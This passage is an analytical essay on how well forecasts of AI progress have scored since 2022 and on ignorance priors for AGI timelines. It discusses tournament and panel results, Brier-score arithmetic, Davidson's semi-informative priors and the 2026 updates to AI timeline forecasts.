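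Such a test needs many questions. Suppose forecasters give each of a set of novel events a 10% chance, and the true frequency is 10%. Showing with 95% reliability that 10% is a better forecast than 15% takes about 400 independent questions. The Good Judgment Project had just over 500 in total. If a tenth of them were novel, those 50 or so questions would be enough to tell whether people who say 10% should have said 30%, but not whether they should have said 15%.

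## How forecasts of AI progress have scored since 2022

Technology made up only a small part of the 2019 tournament's questions. Since then, forecasters have answered many questions about AI, and enough have resolved to show how well they did on a fast-changing subject with few close precedents.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The oldest large set of such forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran it from June to October of that year. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute summarised the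 results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Four of the outcomes it highlights concern what AI systems could do. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. The fourth was reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

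| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

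Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The medians of the participants' forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

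The no-change rule scored well overall because of the mix of subjects. It would have missed all four outcomes in AI, the newest subject, because no AI system had reached any of them when people made their forecasts.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute chose the members and includes the questions. One question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

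The panel answered in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of doing this by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Many of those who gave low forecasts pointed out that one problem had been solved in 25 years. At a constant rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures almost match the typical forecasts on the panel, although this base rate counts solutions by anyone, and in 2025 AI had solved none of the problems.

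In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, argues that one in 25 years is the wrong count because the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years on average. Seven problems open for a century each make about 700 problem-years with one solution. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves one of the remaining six is less than 1% a year, or about 12% by 2040. Mayland's own forecast was 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The biggest influence on him was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he couldn't do that from a base rate for mathematical problems.

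On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid flow do not always have well-behaved solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents relied heavily on a method developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November 2026, also produced with AI.

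The panel's 10% forecast for 2027 may still get a good score. The question resolves "Yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof announced in September 2026 cannot qualify for one by the end of 2027. If the Forecasting Research Institute requires those conditions to be met, the question resolves "No" and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better). If an earlier statement from the Clay Institute is enough, it resolves "Yes" and the forecast gets 0.81.

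Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because he had read the two-year rule, so his figure is almost no evidence of what he expected AI to do. Other panel members may not have noticed the rule. The 10% therefore mixes opinions about mathematics with the effect of the rule, so it is a poor measure of how surprised the experts should have been.

Forecasts on the site Metaculus depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025, and its 73 forecasters gave a median of 1%. In November 2025, forecasters on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave AI a 38% chance. That question is about who will solve the next problem first, and it leaves many years for that to happen. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the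 undecidability* (2024) requires AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

### Coding, revenue and the wider economy

The panel's forecasts have been too low on other measures of what AI can do. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but five problems are a small basis for estimating by how many years.

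*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of the time horizon of AI systems at the end of the year. This measure, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes 80% of the time. The best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

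Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert also expected systems to reach 8 hours only in 2030, which means doubling about every three years after 2026. Together, these forecasts imply that growth was about to slow sharply. The experts may have had reasons, but a forecaster needs an argument for expecting a trend to break as well as for expecting it to continue.

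In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, compared many such forecasts with the results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. His own misses include a 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected 75% by 2030.

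Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium problems in about 2054. Assuming the same chance every year, that implies a little over 2% a year, and less than 5% by the end of 2026. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027.

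Todd and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. Raising every forecast about AI by the same amount would have made these less accurate.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to far exceeding human ability during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. For example, the scenario had the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they chose an average that made them look worse than the alternative they mention. Even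 this scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### What a pull toward 50% would have done

The table treats several of these outcomes as yes-or-no events and gives Brier scores for the original forecast, a forecast moved halfway to 50%, and a 50% forecast. Top forecasters gave the 5% figure in the summer of 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026).

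| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Original | Halfway to 50% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (experts) | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% | Yes | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
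| Hydrogen costs $4.50 or less in 2024 (superforecasters) | 50% | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Moving the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast of the gold medal halfway to 50% would have improved its Brier score by 0.41. The same move on a 1% forecast of something that doesn't happen worsens the score by about 0.065, so the gain on one such miss offsets the loss on about six events that fail to happen. The halfway pull would improve the average score if more than one in seven of the events that superforecasters put at 2.3% came true. Pulling all the way to 50% worsens the score more when an event doesn't happen, and the gain on the gold medal would then offset the loss on fewer than three such events.

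To decide whether to pull AI forecasts toward 50%, a forecaster would need a count of the AI events that people called very unlikely and that did not happen. Nobody seems to have published one. The count would include economic forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gave a 5% chance to AI having a large effect on employment by 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.0025, where lower is better. If she had moved halfway to 50%, her score would be 0.08, and at 50% it would be 0.25.

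On the climate questions, pulling forecasts toward 50% often changes nothing, because a median is already a 50% forecast. A superforecaster whose median price was $4.50 gave a 50% chance to a price at or below $4.50. The pull does help forecasters who were too optimistic. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so she must have given more than a 50% chance to capturing at least 320,000 tonnes, the superforecasters' figure. If she gave it 65%, her score is 0.42, and moving halfway to 50% improves it to 0.33.

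### Why 50% was not the ignorance forecast

These scores make the pull toward 50% look better than it is, because several of the original questions had more than two answers. The tournament asked in which year AI would win Olympiad gold, and people chose the 2025 cut-off afterwards, because that was when it happened. A forecaster in 2022 who spread her probability evenly over the years from 2023 to 2050 would have given 3/28, or 11%, to the first three. Moving the 2.3% forecast halfway to 11% gives 6.5% and a Brier score of 0.87, slightly better than the 0.95 for the unadjusted forecast. With a list running to 2100, the score would have been 0.94. She would have reached 50% only with a list that ended in 2028, which assumes that AI is certain to win gold by then.

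Benchmark scores raise the same difficulty. If a question divides the possible MMLU scores into ten ranges, maximum uncertainty means giving each range 10%, not 50%, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If the superforecasters' 7.2% was their probability for the range in which the score fell, moving it halfway to 10% gives 8.6%, which lowers the log penalty only from 2.63 to 2.45. The experts had given 25%, so the same move would have cut their probability to 17.5% and made their score worse.

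On FrontierMath, pulling the panel's forecast toward maximum uncertainty would have moved it in the wrong direction. The median expert expected a score of 75% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in 2026. A uniform distribution over scores from 0% to 100% has a median of 50%, so mixing it in would have lowered the panel's median. The uniform distribution also gives only a 6% chance to a score of 94% or more.

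Moving the panel's forecasts on the Millennium question halfway to 50% changes them from 10%, 20% and 60% to 30%, 35% and 55%. This raises the probabilities for the two earlier dates but halves the probability of a first solution between 2031 and 2040, from 40% to 20%. A forecaster who did this out of humility about a new technology would become more doubtful that AI could solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

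### Wider ranges or a better trend?

People whose ranges are too narrow make errors in both directions, and the tournament's forecasters were too low on AI and too high on climate technology. Todd can already judge five of the formal forecasts he made for the panel. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and in the other two cases AI progressed much faster than he expected.

Narrow ranges were not the whole problem, though, because most of the misses on AI capabilities fell on the same side of the forecasts. Widening the range around a median that is too low does not correct the median. How much it helps to widen the range or raise the median depends on the case, as revenue forecasts show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI,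 Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents assumed it would grow to two to three times its size in a year. Tripling it gives $19.2 billion. The table shows how each correction changes the probability that a hypothetical forecaster gives to the actual outcome. Her forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of $16 billion and an 80% range of $10 billion to $25.6 billion.

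| Forecast | Chance of $30.4 billion or more |
|---|---|
| Original | 4% |
| Range twice as wide, same median | 19% |
| Median raised to $19.2 billion, same width | 11% |
| Both changes | 27% |

Here the wider range helps more than extending the trend, because revenue grew almost fivefold that year, much faster than the trend.

For benchmarks, people who extended trends did better. The same 421 people forecast five scores a year ahead. Their median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and on a set of machine-learning problems (1.1 against 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts). It was too high on software bugs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity exercises (62% against 82%). Epoch AI attributes the cybersecurity miss partly to respondents who argued that the exercises were hard instead of extending the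 existing trend. Half of these people expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, but those who expected it later did about as well, so that belief doesn't explain the group's success.

A forecaster who follows the trend still has to decide which trend to follow. In early 2025 progress had recently sped up, and Todd didn't know whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and those forecasts were too low because the new trend continued. From 1.5 hours in April 2026, the time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. To choose between these rates or weight them, a forecaster needs a view about what drives the growth.

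A forecaster also has to choose a scale for measuring progress. Todd says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because progress tends to multiply low scores. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will badly underestimate the score a year later.

AI had solved no Millennium problems before September 2026, so extrapolating from that record would have predicted no solutions. Many of the panel's high forecasters relied instead on trends in easier mathematics, such as Olympiad problems and FrontierMath. Low forecasters replied that a gifted pupil can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. This claim about causes was reasonable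 but wrong, and a forecaster who allowed for errors in their model would have given some weight to a smaller gap.

Political and cultural forecasts about AI have done worse than technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted developments up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves before they answer, and then agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but several still compete independently. Nardo thinks the technical forecasts succeeded because people took steady growth curves seriously, and no such curve exists for how a government will react. For political and cultural questions, wide ranges and broad reference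 classes are probably the better guides.

### How much a handful of misses can show

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent outcomes would be, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. All four were likely if progress was fast and unlikely if it was slow. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Because they were linked, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for superforecasters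 and 8.6% for experts. Events that well-calibrated forecasters put at 8.6% happen about one time in twelve.

This weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. If the forecasters greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and all four outcomes together had a 30% chance, the results are at least 13 times as likely as they would be if the superforecasters were sound, and at least 3.5 times as likely as they would be if the experts were. Someone who started with even odds between the two explanations should end up at least 93% confident that the superforecasters greatly underestimated progress, and at least 78% confident that the experts did.

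Later forecasts add to this evidence because people made them after learning of some of the earlier misses. By August 2025, the panel's experts could see that AI had won Olympiad gold years before most people expected, yet their median forecasts for FrontierMath and programming were again too low. Bad luck in 2022 would not explain that. But the faster progress since 2024 could have caused all the later misses, so they count for less than the same number of independent misses would.

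Todd and Alexander were also writing about why forecasts failed, and failures are easier to collect than successes. The survey of 421 people is a fairer sample because its organisers fixed the list of questions in advance. Ten of the questions resolved, including those on the five benchmarks and revenue. Another was about how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. Respondents forecast 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%. The other three were about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Moving those three forecasts halfway to 50% would have changed their average Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.25.

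Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025. By then he had put more weight on the faster trend and changed how he read benchmark scores. He found both corrections by comparing his old forecasts with the results, and both moved his forecasts toward higher scores and earlier dates.

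## What ignorance priors say about when AI will match people

Trends in test scores show how fast AI is improving, but forecasting when it will match people also requires knowing how far it has to go. In a 2021 report for the research funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to forecast without that knowledge. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth conference founded the field, and who hears each year only how much labour and computing power went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what probability she should give in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

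### Counting the years since 1956

The simplest answer treats each year as an attempt that failed. There had been 64 by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule of succession gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in 2021. The chance of another failure is 65/66 for 2021, then 66/67 for 2022, and so on up to 80/81 for 2036. When these sixteen fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

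1 − 65/81 = 19.8%.

Counting in months hardly changes this. After 768 months without success, the chance of success in the next 192 is 1 − 769/961, or 20.0%. With a long record, the rule's estimate is roughly the time ahead divided by the whole period, here 16 years out of 80. The rule also gives even odds that the wait will last until at least 2085, about as long again as it already has.

The bigger problem is that the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is. Someone who applied the rule in 1956 would have been far too optimistic, and the failures since then would have only partly corrected her estimate.

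Starting with too high a chance of early success can also make a forecaster too pessimistic later. Suppose she gives 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under the rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row was only 1 in 65, but if AGI is impossible, failure is certain. By Bayes's theorem, she should be 94% sure by 2020 that AGI is impossible, which leaves about a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. If she had instead assumed that AGI, if possible, had a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in the first year, 64 failures would have been fairly likely (61%). She would then be only 29% sure that AGI is impossible, and her chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6%.

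### Four inputs

Davidson's repair has four inputs: the starting guess of 1/X (which he calls the first-trial probability), the number of imagined successes behind it (virtual successes), the start date, and the definition of a trial. Laplace's rule, as applied above, sets these to 1/2, one virtual success, 1956 and a calendar year.

With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next k trials after n failures is k/(X + n + k − 1), where 1/X is the chance of success on the first trial. If X is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. For the first 16 years after research began in 1956, the formula gives 16/315, or 5.1%, so 64 years of failure lowered the estimate by less than a percentage point. Davidson concluded that the failure so far was weak evidence against AGI by 2036. People who gave AGI by 2036 much less than a 5% chance must have expected, before research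 began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Almost everything then depends on X, which he estimated from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Assumption behind the estimate | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 25% succeed within 100 years | About 1/300 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten, fewer than 0.5 arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
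| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two have occurred | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 falls each year | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He then lowered his estimate to allow for the failed projects that such a list leaves out. Even so, he thought this class could support anything from 1/3000 to 1/50. The second class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to other technologies, implied several world-changing inventions every decade, something would be wrong with it.

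He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Across that range, the forecast for 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%. Halving the number of virtual successes has a much smaller effect, lowering the central forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

The start date matters only if it is extreme. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a failure lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as about 139 trials, and the forecast rose to 3.1%.

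### Researchers and computing power

Calendar years measure effort poorly, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Under the second definition, each doubling of computing power counts as about 70 trials. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so many trials would fall before 2036. With his central inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power.

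He put 30% on each of the three and 10% on AGI being impossible, then reduced the weight of any rule under which the failure to build AGI so far was unlikely. He also gave some weight to starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The result was 8%, almost the same as a plain weighted average, 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) = 8.1. Cautious inputs gave 1%, and hopeful ones 18%.

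The central forecast was a 20% chance by 2100, so the median date was after 2100. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, the forecast chance reaches 10% around 2044.

### Objections to the 8%

The most obvious objection is that someone else would have chosen other reference classes. Davidson notes that reviewers of the report suggested alternatives, and he thought people could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. He called the result a "semi-informative prior", a fair name because most of its information came from the record of other technologies. Without that record, the forecast would have been Laplace's 20%.

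He also chose his range in 2021, knowing that AGI had not arrived. If that knowledge made him favour a low first-trial probability, he counted the 64 failures twice and his forecast was too low. The Dartmouth participants were more hopeful than he was, which is some reason to start higher, but hardly a reason to start at 50% for the first year.

Another complaint is that the rule assumes the same chance of success on every trial, although nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1960. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. This made the chance of success much lower in the first decades, but later the two kinds of model gave estimates within a factor of two of each other. This is because the step-by-step model has no information about how many steps remain after 64 years, which might be one or dozens.

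The most serious limitation, which he stated himself, is that by design the method does not account for how close AI is to AGI or how fast it is getting there. In 2021 he thought this made the forecasts for the next few years too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI.

### Which way humility points

People also use ignorance to argue against existing forecasts. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) mainly attacks a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it much sooner, and had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

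In the dialogue, a character called Humbali tells Yudkowsky that he should move toward the later dates because he might be wrong. Humbali argues that someone who expects AGI soon puts more probability on each of the coming years, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that a forecaster in doubt should move toward maximum entropy, and so toward a later median.

Yudkowsky answers with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. An ignorance prior could produce it, since humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI. The distribution has very high entropy, but it gives AGI only a 1% or 2% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali concedes that anyone who proposed it would be overconfident. He then decides that the most uncertain forecast a person can make has a median 30 years away, which was already his own forecast.

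The reply works because a date has no maximum-entropy distribution unless someone first sets a last possible year. An even spread over the next hundred years has 6.6 bits of entropy, and one over ten thousand years has 13.3. The ten-thousand-year spread gives AGI a 0.3% chance of arriving in the next 30 years. If the question is simply whether AGI will arrive within 30 years, maximum entropy gives 50%. Someone whose own estimate is 5% would therefore lower it if they used the ten-thousand-year spread and raise it if they used the yes-or-no question.

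Widening a forecast's range need not move its median. Suppose a forecaster's median wait for AGI is 10 years, her 80% range is 5 to 20 years, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If she doubles the width on that scale, the range becomes 2.5 to 40 years. Her chance of waiting more than 30 years rises from 2% to 15%, and her chance of AGI within three years rises from 1% to 13%.

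Humbali has a point about people who are nearly sure that AGI is very close. AGI can't arrive in the past, so someone who gives 90% to the next two years has little room to add probability on the early side, and almost any other forecast they mix in will push their median later. That is a reason to take other forecasts into account if they deserve it, but Yudkowsky thought Cotra's did not. He moved his own dates a little later because he had noticed that events usually took longer than he expected, not because of her forecast.

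Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of her assumptions held up, but that her median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result from less computing power. She had assumed about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computing power behind AI grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 update of the model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

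Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. She took her starting figures mainly from one paper, then assumed slower progress because she doubted that gains on narrow tasks would carry over to transformative AI. That caution made her forecast worse, and her critics would have found the problem by asking which input was least reliable. They could not have learned from a general appeal to uncertainty whether her date was too early or too late.

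### Dates given in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

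The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying their forecasts by 80% to remove that assumption gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s. Even so, their probability of AGI by 2100 was four times the one from Davidson's prior.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects it far sooner, though its dates have moved both ways. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 until early 2025, when he moved it to 2028, partly because of an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he moved his median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI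 so good at programming that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed.

Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecast that AI better than any human team at AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The main evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive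 version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people reacted too strongly. His first objection is that the METR report is about automating AI research. Many people who forecast later dates accept that this may happen soon, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that is slow to collect. This is a good objection to the forecast about white-collar work, but not to the one about AI research.

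He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic had good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, and METR did not rule this out as an important cause. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself speed up progress by 24%. But this affects the explanation more than the date, because Lifland and colleagues found that extending the recent pace, with no further acceleration, also leads to superhuman AI research by about the end of 2027. The compute explanation would push the date back much only if the pace fell again.

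Tadepalli's third argument is about informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the true figure were even 7, the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, which he finds hard to believe. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. This excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect must be larger, though probably well short of 7. He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, which is surprising if the company with the best internal AI pulls steadily ahead.

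Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between them. He puts superhuman AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He also warns that people who give dates often mean different things by them. The panel's AGI has to be on sale and fairly cheap, but an AI researcher used inside one company doesn't have to be either. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from the valley but has no clear edge up close. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from disagreement about what counts as AGI.

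### How much the prior still matters

Since 2020 the chance of AGI by 2036 under the prior has fallen steadily, while AI has improved faster than most people expected. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 would then be 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. The method counts the year in which AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems as one more failure, the same as 1974. The omission that made the short-term forecasts too high in 2021 now makes them too low.

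A forecaster can start from the prior and add the evidence it ignores. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI as capable as today's would exist by 2026 if AGI arrives by 2036, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The evidence is ten times as likely in the first case, so by Bayes's theorem she should multiply her prior odds by ten. The table shows the result for the low, central and high estimates in Davidson's 2021 forecast, and for evidence ten times as strong.

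| Starting chance of AGI by 2036 | Evidence 10 times as likely if AGI is near | Evidence 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% |

If the evidence is of the weaker kind, the choice of reference classes still determines whether AGI by 2036 is unlikely or probable. The choice matters much less with the stronger kind, so there is little reason to argue over whether X should be 100 or 300.

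A high probability of AGI in a single year requires stronger evidence. With X at 300, the calendar-year rule gives AGI in 2027 a 1 in 370 chance. Raising that to 35% takes evidence about 200 times as likely if AGI is coming in 2027 as if it isn't, and raising it to 65% takes evidence nearly 700 times as likely. Evidence can be this strong. Someone waiting for a ship gives a low chance to its arriving on any particular day, but a much higher one once she sees it on the horizon.

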